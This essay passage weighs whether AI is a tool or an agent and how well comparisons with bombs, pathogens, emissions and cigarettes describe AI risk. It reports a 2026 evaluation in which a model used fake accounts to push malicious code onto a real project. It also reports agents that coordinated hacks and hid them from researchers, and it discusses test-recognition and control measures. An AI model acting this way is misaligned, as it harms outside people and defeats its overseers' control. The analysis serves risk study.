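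Bacteria that evolve resistance are the hardest case to classify. Doctors prescribe an antibiotic, the susceptible bacteria die, the few with a protective mutation multiply, and the drug stops working. Because the population responds to the countermeasure, past cure rates do not predict future ones in the way that past storms help predict future storms. No bacterium chose to resist, though. Dennett would allow the intentional stance here, since he thought natural selection gives good reason to expect behaviour that suits an organism's needs. But selection works only on what has already happened, so bacteria cannot anticipate a drug and prepare for it, or feign susceptibility in the laboratory and resist in the hospital. By the definitions used here they are a hazard that adapts, and planners who assume all hazards behave like storms will underestimate them.

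A guard dog is clearly an agent. If it finds the gate shut, it may look for a gap in the hedge. Dennett observed that even the most hard-headed people predict animals by their beliefs and desires. For example, anyone who sees a mouse between a cat and a piece of cheese knows which way the mouse will go. The dog is also a tool, because its owner keeps it for a purpose, and it may pursue goals the owner doesn't share, for instance by biting the postman.

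### Where current AI systems fall

Where an AI system falls among these cases depends on what it is connected to. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can have very different degrees of agency in different settings. They contrast a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that carries out trades worth millions of dollars. A chatbot that answers a single question affects the world only through the person who reads the answer, and for that use "tool" is a fair description. The same model with a browser, the ability to run code and several hours to work may look for another approach whenever one is blocked.

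In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well AI models could hack. It asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the most serious case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model tried to reach the data through a real software project maintained by outsiders. It submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

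This was not the only case. The institute's August report, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at its challenges. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 did things outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

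The system in the worst case was an agent by any of the definitions above. The testers gave it a goal, and it worked out how to pursue it. When a person stood between the model and the goal, it treated the person's reluctance as a problem to work around. A homing missile cannot do that, and unlike the responses Morris wrote into his worm, this one had not been written in advance by anyone.

It is harder to say whether the system was also misaligned. Its overall goal was the one the testers had set, but it pursued that goal in the wrong way. UK AISI counts that as a failure of alignment, because it defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, "including respecting the limits it has been given". On this view the incident is like the case of the user who asks for money and gets the proceeds of a theft. It is very different from the deceptive alignment that most worries Shah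 and colleagues.

Mythos 5's behaviour might be closer to a mistake if it believed that the people it was targeting were simulated, as the network was. It often reasoned that they were, and UK AISI's August report left open how far it had recognised that they were real. UK AISI researchers later replayed the situation in simulated copies of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026), by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, reports that the model's reasons for thinking the people were simulated were invalid. It also reports that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. This counts against the explanation that it made a mistake, because a system that can state the relevant fact when asked does not simply lack it. Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar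 but less marked results in other companies' models.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents the month before, Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 was an outlier on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness. The company searched the model's training for a single root cause but did not find one.

The institute shares the responsibility. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, and it acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It has since improved its monitoring and its sandboxing, which means running a model where it cannot reach real systems. In its technical report, UK AISI (2026) describes alignment as only one measure against such behaviour. A sandbox resembles the precautions engineers take with hazards,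 and it would have worked here without anyone needing to know what the model believed.

Newer models behaved better when researchers replayed the scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why. One explanation is better training, and Anthropic attributes a decline in biased reasoning across its models to training changes. The other is that the newer models more often recognise a test. If recognition explains the improvement, *r* has risen and the good results are weaker evidence about real use. Recognition can also have the opposite effect, because a model that does harm only when it believes its victims are simulated would look worse in a test than it would be in the world. Järviniemi and colleagues nonetheless advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even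 when the model reasons that nothing is real. Mythos 5's case supports this advice, since it reasoned this way about real people.

### The case that AI is a tool

Many scholars reject the word "agent" for AI. The historian Harari takes the opposite view in the interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, saying that AI "is not a tool. It's an agent." When he repeated the claim on American television, Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, called it erroneous but increasingly dominant in *AI is not an agent* (2025). She distinguishes three ways of talking about AI, as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool, and defends the last. Her humanist definition of an agent requires forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness (roughly, monitoring and correcting one's own conduct) and self-reflection, and she holds that machines are currently incapable of these. She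 also argues that talk of AI agency takes agency away from ordinary people and in effect gives it to those who design and control the machines.

Some of this disagreement is about how to define "agent". If agency requires self-reflection, the guard dog may not be an agent either, but it can still bite. The argument about misalignment needs only a weaker definition, in which an agent is a system that selects actions toward a goal and changes them when something gets in its way. A critic of Harari who denies that Mythos 5 has intentions in Margaryan's sense still has to explain why it made the fake accounts. A ready explanation is that doing so would help get the code accepted, and that explanation takes the intentional stance.

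Margaryan's position is also partly a recommendation, since she writes that AI should remain firmly under human control and serve human purposes. People who worry about misalignment want the same thing, but they doubt that it will happen by itself, and calling a system a tool does not ensure that it will behave like one.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely less on a definition. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, and think this will require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly and do not let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. In their view, a system that took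 its instructions disastrously literally would fail at these early stages. They know that models sometimes deceive their testers but consider this an engineering problem to be dealt with during development and after release.

This is the strongest version of the tool position because it could be true even of systems that are agents in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's sense. The July incident gives it some support, because the institute noticed the activity, the maintainer did not take the code, and the remedy was better engineering. But the argument that early stages will expose bad systems depends on the assumption behind the 0.3 per cent, that a system behaves the same way whether the stakes are low or high. That assumption is reasonable for electricity, but it is the point in dispute for a system that may recognise when it is in a trial. UK AISI also gave Mythos 5, a very capable model, internet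 access because this was its standard practice in hacking tests, rather than putting it through a gradual series of harmless tasks.

Another objection is to the language used to describe AI. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of research on the habit of seeing human qualities in machines, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) warn that mentalistic words lead even experts to overestimate AI systems. They add that descriptions of autonomous minds can feed both inflated hopes and catastrophic fears. The habit is old and easily triggered. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, people who watched triangles and circles move about a screen described pursuit, conflict and escape. Fluent text is a far stronger trigger, and Freire and colleagues coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind behind it, after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They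 suggest that researchers describe what they observed in a system's outputs instead of what the system did.

The warning is fair, and it applies to people who compare AI to a scheming employee or an alien, but it is a weaker objection to the definitions given here. Freire and colleagues distinguish acting with some autonomy toward specified goals, which they accept that AI systems can do, from human-like intention and moral responsibility, for which they see no strong evidence. They call something that has only the first an "agentic tool". Psychologists likewise distinguish attributing agency, such as planning and self-control, from attributing experience, such as pain, and ordinary people seem able to keep the two apart. In a study that the review cites, participants who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were more likely to take its advice, but those who credited it with consciousness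 were not. Dennett thought that the intentional stance was anthropomorphic only in a "conceptually innocent" way, because it carries over rationality, perception and action but leaves out human feelings and outlook.

Avoiding the language of goals also has a drawback. It would be accurate to describe the July incident as a sequence of outputs that included requests to create accounts, but a reader would not learn that the accounts served to pressure someone who stood in the way, or think to ask what the system might do about the next obstacle.

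### Whether calling AI an agent excuses its makers

The most serious complaint about agent language is political. Freire and colleagues fear that companies will escape blame for failures by attributing them to their AI "agent". Phrases such as "the AI decided" draw attention away from the people who chose the data, the design and the customers. If a self-driving car kills someone, talk of the car's poor judgment may shield the developers and operators who are responsible. The review adds that such talk could draw legislators into pointless debates about giving machines legal personhood or punishing them.

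At least one company has tried to blame its AI system for a mistake. An Air Canada chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and when he asked for the refund it had promised, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay. The fear that companies will use this excuse therefore has a basis, but the excuse failed here on the ordinary ground that a company is responsible for what is on its website.

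The law has long dealt with agents that act for someone else. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention the duties that directors owe to shareholders and attorneys to clients, as well as the rules on a delegate's authority. Dog owners and employers regularly pay for harm they did not choose, and an owner's carelessness is worse because the dog has a will of its own. A company that releases a system it knows may pursue unwanted goals is in a similar position, so calling the system an agent gives a reason to accuse the company of carelessness.

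"Tool" also offers makers an excuse. People usually blame the user for what a tool does, and a manufacturer that describes its product as a neutral instrument invites this. Whether "tool" or "agent" protects companies better depends on how people assign blame, and not all the evidence favours the critics of agent language. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments (*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, 2026), participants who learned of the developer's role judged that role highly causal.

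Anthropic's response to the July incident illustrates both what these critics fear and the reply to them. The company applied the word "dishonesty", which describes a moral fault, to its model. But investigating the model's conduct meant examining the company's own work, because only Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 and only its staff could look in the training for the cause.

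## What bombs, pathogens, emissions and cigarettes do and do not show about AI

Anthropic built Mythos 5, owned it and could examine its training, but nobody at the company chose to have it pressure a stranger into accepting malicious code. A bomb's owner doesn't have this kind of problem. In their first premise, the critics extend this point to all the usual comparisons, saying that bombs, pathogens, emissions and cigarettes have no goals and do harm through the people who use, release, emit or sell them.

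We can test the premise by asking, for each source, who chooses the harm, whether the source responds to countermeasures, and whether possessing it means controlling it. The answers also help show what the comparison gets right about AI and what it leaves out.

### Bombs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would kill us all, think nuclear weapons are far simpler to manage than AI. The page *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?* on the book's website gives ten differences between the two.

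Six of the ten points concern people, physics or scale, and someone who thinks AI has no goals could accept all six. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Venture-backed companies are not multiplying the world's warheads by ten every year. Engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be before they build it, physicists agree that bombs kill people, and bombs are hard to copy. World leaders work to prevent nuclear war because it could kill them and their families.

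The other four concern what the thing can do without people. Nuclear weapons are not smarter than humanity, and they do not copy themselves, improve themselves or make plans. Copying doesn't require a goal, since viruses copy themselves without one. Intelligence and self-improvement make an agent better at reaching its goal, whatever the goal is. Only the point about plans concerns whether the thing has a goal at all. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if a country builds a nuclear weapon, it "owns the nuke", and its scientists need not fear that the weapon will outgrow them and object to having an owner.

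Yudkowsky and Soares concede that AI has one advantage over nuclear reactors, whose physics nobody can choose. People who fully understood the AI they were building could choose a good deal about how it thinks, but Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody is close to understanding AI that well.

The remark about ownership matters because much of what people say about nuclear weapons relies on an inference from possession to control:

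1. A state possesses a bomb.
2. The bomb goes off only if somebody with access to it sets it off.
3. The state decides who has access.
4. Therefore the state decides whether the bomb goes off.

If this is right, the main worry is which states have bombs. Amodei's remark that selling AI chips to China is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea makes sense on this reasoning. But the second step is false for a misaligned AI. Restricting access limits who can instruct the system, but the system may do harm that none of those people asked for. So its owner can satisfy the first and third steps without deciding whether the harm happens.

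The risk of losing control of a technology can change whether it is sensible to race for it. Suppose two rival countries are developing a technology worth 100 to whichever gets it first and nothing to the other, and that hurrying raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 80 per cent. If possession means control, hurrying is worth 80 and taking care is worth 50, so the country should hurry. Now suppose the winner may lose control, which would mean a loss of 1,000 to each country, and that the risk of this is 5 per cent with care and 10 per cent in a hurry. Taking care is then worth 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −2.5 and hurrying is worth 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −28, so taking care is better. With risks of 1 and 2 per cent, hurrying would still be better, at 58.4 against 39.5. The decision therefore depends on how likely a loss of control is, which someone who reasons from the bomb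 leaves out of the calculation.

By the autumn of 2026 there was evidence that the number was not zero. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents carried out a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September OpenAI disclosed more hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards, as Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, pointed out that people had told the agents to exploit a software flaw, and that the agents had worked out how to cooperate and hide what they did from researchers. Since people had set the task, this is weak evidence that AI systems acquire ultimate goals of their own, but OpenAI did not control what its own agents did.

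States also had to work to keep control of their bombs. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes permissive action links, cryptographic locks that restrict access to a nuclear weapon. Before these locks existed, a thief or a disobedient officer might have been able to use a state's weapon. The paper reports that the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union, and it quotes Jason Matheny, a former American security official, who wants an equivalent for AI that each country would be glad to see its rivals use. The locks work on bombs because the threat comes from people and the warhead does not try to unlock itself. A lock for a misaligned AI would also have to withstand the AI's own attempts to get past it.

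The doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) comes closer to misalignment than an ordinary bomb does. The Soviet Union has built it to go off automatically after an attack, and nobody can switch it off, so its owners don't control it. But it follows one rule that they chose, which makes it more like a thermostat than an AI that looks for ways to reach a goal.

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, calculated whether an explosion might start a reaction that burned the whole atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. The mathematician Richard Hamming checked some of the arithmetic and worried about the formulas behind it. Had the physicists been wrong, the bomb would have killed everyone, including its owners, though none of them wanted that, and nobody would have survived to learn from the mistake. This resembles an AI catastrophe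 much more closely than the bombing of a city does. But the atmosphere could not have hidden the danger from the people checking for it, as a misaligned AI might.

The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind* uses the Wright brothers as a case study in developing a dangerous technology. The danger they faced was a crash like the one that killed the glider pilot Otto Lilienthal. A reader replied that in a closer analogy to AI, the Wrights would worry that aeroplanes might "decide" to fly safely until people had invented jet engines, and then "decide" to crash all at once.

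Safe flights are good evidence that an ordinary aircraft is safe. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a new model has a flaw that causes a crash once in 100 flights. After 300 safe flights, that chance falls to about half a per cent, because a flawed model would probably have crashed by then. Now suppose the engineer instead thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the aircraft are waiting to crash later. After 300 safe flights the chance is still one in ten, because waiting aircraft would have flown safely too. Another reader objected that AI had so far developed like a normal technology and had not shown the expected drive for power. The incidents of 2026 weaken that objection. Even without them, an absence of trouble would not have been good evidence against this worry, because an AI that was waiting would not cause trouble yet. This also makes the worry hard to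 test.

### Pathogens

The reader who imagined the waiting aircraft was a biologist, and suggested that biologists may find it easier to think about AI because they work with things that multiply, mutate and spread. Pathogens are a problem for the first premise because nobody has to use or release them. A virus can pass from an animal to a person and then around the world. Pathogens also copy themselves, so self-replication, which is on Yudkowsky and Soares's list, separates AI from bombs but not from influenza.

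Pathogens also respond to countermeasures, and drug resistance can take over very fast. Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria, 100 of which happen to resist an antibiotic. The drug kills all but one in 100,000 of the others, leaving about 10,000 of them and the 100 resistant ones. Resistant bacteria now make up about 1 per cent of the population, up from one in ten million. If the infection grows back to a billion and the doctor prescribes the same drug, about 9,900 ordinary bacteria survive alongside about ten million resistant ones, so 99.9 per cent of the population is resistant after two courses.

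The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that if AI programs began to reproduce in the wild, any imperfect attempt to contain them would favour the programs best able to get round it. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry agrees. The title refers to Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who chops an enchanted broom in half and then has two to deal with. In Boudry's version, each blow of the axe also selects for brooms that are harder to destroy.

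Boudry does not think this is happening yet. He distinguishes domesticated AI, whose developers decide which versions survive, from feral AI, which would reproduce without human supervision. Müller and his co-authors reply that breeders choose animals for traits such as milk and fur, which have little to do with whether people can control the animal, whereas developers select AI for intelligence. Boudry answers that chess computers became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. Chess computers do show that ability alone produces no wish to escape, but they can only move pieces, so they are weak evidence about an agent that can open accounts and write to strangers.

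A pathogen can get out of its owner's control. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet state had restricted access to the spores, but they drifted over its own citizens. Of the four comparisons, pathogens best prepare an audience for a danger that escapes its owner. They also provide a good argument for acting early, because 100 cases that double every three days become more than 100,000 in a month.

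A pathogen lacks foresight and adapts only over many generations. An AI agent can look for a way around an obstacle it hasn't met before within a single task, as Mythos 5 did when it needed a maintainer's approval. The agent might also have read about the obstacle beforehand. Boudry notes that blind evolution can produce deception without any intention to deceive, but only if deceptive variants outcompete honest ones over many generations. A system that understood what its overseers wanted to see could deceive them on its first attempt.

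A pathogen is also limited in what it can attack. David Manheim argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that a pathogen attacks its hosts' bodies, which have evolved defences and which medicine understands better every year. AI could act through computers, infrastructure, courts and politics, most of which were not designed to withstand attack. One commenter objected that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems, and another that few immunologists would call their field well understood. Manheim replied that other hosts are fixed targets much as people are, and that immunologists at least have established, though expensive, methods for finding answers.

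Boudry doubts that feral AI would end the world, partly because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. One reason is that a parasite that kills its hosts too fast runs out of new ones to infect. An AI that needed people to run its power stations would depend on them in a similar way, but unlike a parasite, it could plan for a time when it no longer needed them. Boudry notes an exception, that early humans wiped out many large animals, but answers that feral AI would face domesticated AI working for people. That is reassuring if the domesticated AI is aligned.

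Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost all the AI leaders its journalists asked privately named a killer pathogen as the risk that worried them most, because advanced models could help a bad actor create one. That is a serious risk of misuse, but it is different from the risk of an AI that spreads like a virus.

### Emissions

People who burn coal aren't trying to warm the planet. Suppose that each of 100 countries can gain 10 units by polluting, and that each country's pollution does 50 units of damage, spread evenly over all of them. A country's own pollution harms it by only 0.5 units, so it is better off polluting whatever the others do. But if all 100 pollute, each gains 10 and suffers 50, which leaves it 40 worse off than if none had polluted, and no country could have prevented this alone.

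This is the structural risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, and it is why Krueger called AI risk "like climate change". If each company gains by skipping tests while everyone bears the danger, the companies are in the same position as the countries. *Analysis of key AI analogies*, which covers the similarities and differences in seven popular comparisons, lists this temptation to free-ride and the power of the private companies involved as similarities between AI and climate change.

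Emissions do not respond to countermeasures, although emitters do. A steelmaker, for example, may move its furnaces abroad when its country taxes carbon. The climate does have feedbacks. Warming can thaw frozen ground, which then releases more greenhouse gas, but the ground would thaw in the same way if nobody were trying to stop it. Carbon dioxide also does not behave differently when scientists measure it.

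The question about possession hardly applies to emissions. A company owns its coal and decides whether to burn it, but nobody owns the gas afterwards. Climate models suggest that if everyone stopped emitting carbon dioxide, temperatures would roughly level off. People who think only of emissions might likewise expect the danger from AI to stop growing once companies agreed to stop building more powerful systems. That would be true of the danger from future systems, but a misaligned system already in use could go on pursuing its goal and might try to prevent the agreement.

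*Analysis of key AI analogies* lists agency as a difference between AI and both electricity and nuclear weapons, but not between AI and climate change. The differences it lists for climate change include the stronger scientific consensus about climate and the slower pace of change. It may leave out agency because carbon dioxide obviously has no goals. But agency is the difference that matters most for misalignment, because a coalition that completely solved the free-rider problem would still have to make its AI do what the coalition wanted.

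Ma reports that Hinton used carbon dioxide in a different kind of example, in which people tell an AI to reduce the amount of it in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent might conclude that the best way was to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. Here emissions are the problem people want to solve, and the AI's choice of solution is the danger. Hinton did not think intelligence would remove that danger, since even a clever system might take control away from people simply to get things done.

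### Cigarettes

Cigarettes do harm when people use them as the seller intends, without any misuse or malfunction. The many deaths that result are an unwanted side effect of a profitable business, and tobacco companies have long known to expect them. So a listener who learned about AI only from the comparison to cigarettes would have no particular reason to expect misuse or accident, as the critics' fourth premise predicts.

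A cigarette has no goals, but the company selling it does, and the company responds to countermeasures. When smokers became worried about tar, manufacturers sold "light" cigarettes whose filters had tiny holes that let in air. Testing machines recorded low levels of tar, but smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips and inhaled more deeply, so they took in much more than the machines measured. In 2006 an American federal judge found that the companies had deceived the public about these products. Light cigarettes, like Volkswagen's diesel cars, did better in the laboratory than in use, and in both cases people were responsible for the deceit.

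A smoker can possess cigarettes without being in control of them. Most American smokers say they want to quit, but nicotine makes quitting hard. However, addiction works by changing what the smoker wants, and the cigarettes themselves take no action to stop the smoker from quitting.

The cigarette comparison suits AI products whose makers profit from holding people's attention and know more about the harm than they admit. Boudry uses it this way. He writes that if developers or users select AI systems for being engaging, the systems may do social harm, as cigarettes designed to be addictive did. But in his view the harm still comes from human intentions such as making money, and calling the system itself selfish adds nothing to the explanation.

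He is right about a chatbot that flatters its users because the company wants them to keep talking. But a chatbot can also learn to flatter when the company would prefer it to be frank, which Shah and colleagues count as misalignment. A cigarette manufacturer that wants less nicotine can use less, but an AI developer that wants less flattery has to retrain the system and then check whether the training worked. So a comparison with cigarettes covers harm that the seller accepts for profit, but not behaviour that the seller is trying to get rid of.

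### The answers side by side

The table includes a misaligned AI as a standard against which to judge the other four.

| | Who chooses the harm? | Does it respond to countermeasures? | Does possessing it mean controlling it? | What the comparison gets right about AI | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | Whoever orders its use | No, but the people who hold it do | Largely, with good locks and loyal staff | Scale of harm, rivalry between states, an AI that obeys a harmful order | A weapon with plans of its own |
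| Pathogen | Nobody in a natural outbreak, an attacker in a deliberate one | Yes, by blind selection over generations | No, it can escape | Copying, spread without help, the value of acting early | Foresight and a wide choice of targets |
| Emissions | Nobody, though emitters know the effect | No, but emitters do | Nobody possesses the gas once it is in the air | Separate choices that add up to a shared harm | Any opponent apart from other people |
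| Cigarettes | Nobody wants the deaths, but the company accepts them | No, but the company does | Not for an addicted smoker | Profit, concealment, harm in normal use | Behaviour that the seller does not want either |
| Misaligned AI | The system, against its owner's wishes | Yes, possibly before people apply them | No | – | – |

Bombs, pathogens, emissions and cigarettes don't have goals in the sense that an agent does, so the first half of the premise is true. The second half, that the harm comes through people, is false for a natural pandemic. People can make a pandemic worse by travelling or better by staying at home, but it can start without anyone causing it.

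The critics can repair the premise by narrowing it to the claim that none of the four can work out what people will do and act to thwart them. That is true even of bacteria. But the critics can then no longer say that hazard comparisons in general suggest something that stays passive until a person uses it. That complaint fits bombs very well and pathogens much less well.

### Severity and mechanism

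People who make these comparisons could accept the whole table and reply that they meant to convey only how bad the harm could be and how urgently people should act, not how it would happen. On this defence, a comparison of severity ("this could kill as many people as that") is separate from a comparison of mechanism ("this would kill people in the way that does"), and hearers should judge each by whether it is true.

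*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI to nuclear technology "in terms of consequences rather than physics". Hinton told Reuters in 2023 that he thought AI had become a bigger threat to people than climate change, as Fortune (2023) reported. He was comparing the size of the threats, not how they cause harm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends the nuclear comparison as imperfect but useful, partly because advances in military AI pose risks on a comparable scale, and partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence, so the comparison saves explanation.

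Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that their case for the comparison often rests on the scale of the possible harm. She also argues that nuclear history is useful even if the two technologies are not alike, because it gives researchers a vocabulary for discussing strategy, examples of proposals that failed, and evidence that governments once took very ambitious proposals seriously. Researchers can also learn from the differences, for example by finding that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

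That last benefit depends on somebody noticing the relevant difference. The differences that Hatz found researchers stressing include AI's intangible software, its speed of progress, the leading role of private companies and the difficulty of verifying agreements, but not AI's possible goals. Klyman and Piliero list ten features that only AI has, and the closest to agency is that it "can resemble human intelligence". These specialists were looking for ways in which the comparison fails, so their omission shows that studying it closely doesn't guarantee finding the difference that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. It doesn't show that the comparison misled them, since most were writing about what states and companies should do, and for that purpose it is convenient to assume that whoever has an AI system controls it.

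A writer who means to compare only the severity of AI and nuclear weapons may also carry over other parts of the comparison without noticing. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* says AI is like nuclear technology only in its consequences, then immediately discusses AI's peaceful and malicious uses and the pressure for it to spread, both of which belong to the concern over who gets nuclear weapons. It later mentions that AI systems are opaque and behave in unexpected ways, but it calls the speed at which AI spreads the key difference from nuclear technology.

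Other critics compare AI to a different mechanism of harm. *Today's AI Threat*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that AI is less like nuclear war than nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Its examples are disinformation, polarisation and a loss of trust that spread through social systems. This comparison corrects the picture of one sudden explosion, but it still doesn't represent AI as an agent with its own plans.

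### Hinton's nuclear comparison

Hinton has used nuclear war to make a point about misalignment itself. After he left Google in 2023, he said he wanted people to worry about how to stop AI systems "getting control over us". He thought all countries faced this threat together, and he compared it to nuclear weapons in a remark broadcast in On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*: "If there's a nuclear war, we all lose."

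Hinton was comparing who loses, not how severe the harm is or how it happens. In an ordinary war one side can hope to gain what the other loses, but both sides lose a nuclear war. He argued that everyone would also lose from an AI takeover, so rivals have a reason to cooperate against it. Bennett and Cuevas report in *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society* that he made the same argument on American television that May. He said that machines taking over would threaten the Chinese, the Americans and the Europeans alike, as a global nuclear war did, and that countries had cooperated to make such a war less likely.

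By then Hinton had already explained the mechanism without comparing AI to bombs. People give an AI a goal and let it create subgoals, just as someone who wants to get to the airport makes a subgoal of finding a taxi. The AI notices that having more control makes almost any goal easier to reach, so it tries to get more control. A viewer who followed this explanation knew what Hinton was afraid of before he mentioned nuclear war.

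In Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton used the nuclear comparison to separate misalignment from misuse. He expected countries to cooperate on preventing AI from dominating humanity, because no country wants that, but not on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons or fake videos, where their interests conflict. He likened the cooperation he expected to American and Soviet efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons, according to *'Godfather of AI' warns governments to collaborate before it's too late*. To explain the danger itself, he compared AI to a cute tiger cub that becomes dangerous when it grows up, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's report on the same event, *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025).

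Hinton's comparison to nuclear war is a good counterexample to any claim that hazard comparisons must hide misalignment, but it has a weakness. In a nuclear war, the danger to a country comes from its enemy's weapons, and everyone loses because both sides fire. In an AI takeover, the danger may come from a country's own system, and everyone could lose without any enemy doing anything. A government that believes it will control any AI it possesses will not see this shared loss. It will see AI as a prize and worry only that a rival will win it. So the comparison works for people who already accept that an AI system might escape its owner's control, but it cannot persuade anyone else of that.

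### Whether listeners can borrow only one feature

Many listeners know too little about AI to tell which parts of a comparison with nuclear weapons don't apply. A defender of hazard comparisons can reasonably expect people to pick out the intended likeness, as they do when they hear that someone is as tough as nails. But that phrase is easy to interpret because everyone already knows what people are made of.

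A commenter on Manheim's essay argued that nobody can talk about AI without analogies, because even "AI runs on computer chips" makes people think of other things that run on chips. On this view, whether a comparison is good depends on whether the point someone is making relies on a feature that the two things share. Manheim agreed that ideal reasoners could keep the similarities and differences apart, but said that real people were not doing so. He accepted comparisons that name the shared feature, such as saying that AI is like COVID-19 in growing exponentially, so people need to intervene early. He objected to saying, without more detail, that AI poses uncontrollable risks like those of pathogens.

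So both sides can accept comparisons like Hinton's to nuclear war, in which the speaker says how the two are alike. They disagree about what happens when the speaker doesn't explain the likeness or the explanation gets lost. Explanations often get lost because a headline has room for a comparison but not for an account of subgoals. In November 2026 Hinton told Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, that a superintelligent AI could easily get rid of people if it saw them as an obstacle. The headline refers to Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded in 1986 after operators had disabled safety systems during a test. The line below it mentions "alien beings" that could threaten mankind. A reader who stopped at the headline would picture an industrial accident rather than an AI getting rid of people.

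Measuring how frightened people are cannot settle the disagreement, because a nuclear comparison will make people more worried about AI whether they take from it only the severity or the whole story of a weapon in the wrong hands. To tell the two groups apart, researchers would have to ask people who or what they think would start the disaster, whether anyone would want it, and whether the AI's owner could stop it.

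## What audiences take AI risk to be

According to the critics' third and fourth premises, audiences apply the causal story of a familiar hazard to AI and therefore expect misuse or accident. Surveys can show how common such beliefs are, but researchers need an experiment to find out whether a comparison causes them. Someone who has heard that AI is like the bomb might tell a pollster that the danger is a terrorist with a powerful chatbot, but the same person might have given that answer without hearing the comparison.

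### What people fear without a comparison

Between April and August 2025 the polling company Civiqs asked Americans to say in their own words how AI was unsafe. *Public Perceptions of AI* (Civiqs, 2025) sorts 4,565 of their answers into eleven groups by the concern each person expressed most strongly. An AI program helped with the sorting, and Civiqs staff reviewed it. Civiqs left out people who did not think AI was unsafe or were unsure, so the percentages describe only worried people. The last column of the table gives the kind of risk that each group's typical answer seems closest to, which is a matter of judgement.

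| Main concern | Share of answers | Closest kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| False or mistaken output | 21% | Accident |
| Malicious use | 14% | Misuse |
| Too little control and regulation | 12% | Structural |
| Dependence and loss of critical thinking | 11% | Structural |
| Lost jobs and economic disruption | 9% | Structural |
| Deepfakes, impersonation and identity fraud | 8% | Misuse |
| AI becoming autonomous | 8% | Misalignment |
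| Loss of privacy | 7% | Misuse or structural |
| Biased programming or output | 7% | Misuse or accident |
| Environmental damage | 2% | Structural |
| Cheating in schools | 1% | Misuse |

Malicious use and deepfakes together account for 22 per cent of the answers about people's main fear, and AI becoming autonomous accounts for 8 per cent. One respondent thought the technology itself was harmless and blamed "humans with bad intentions". But the people who feared autonomous AI had a fairly accurate idea of misalignment. One wrote that AI "may become autonomous and work outside the parameters of its makers", and many others mentioned the film *The Terminator*.

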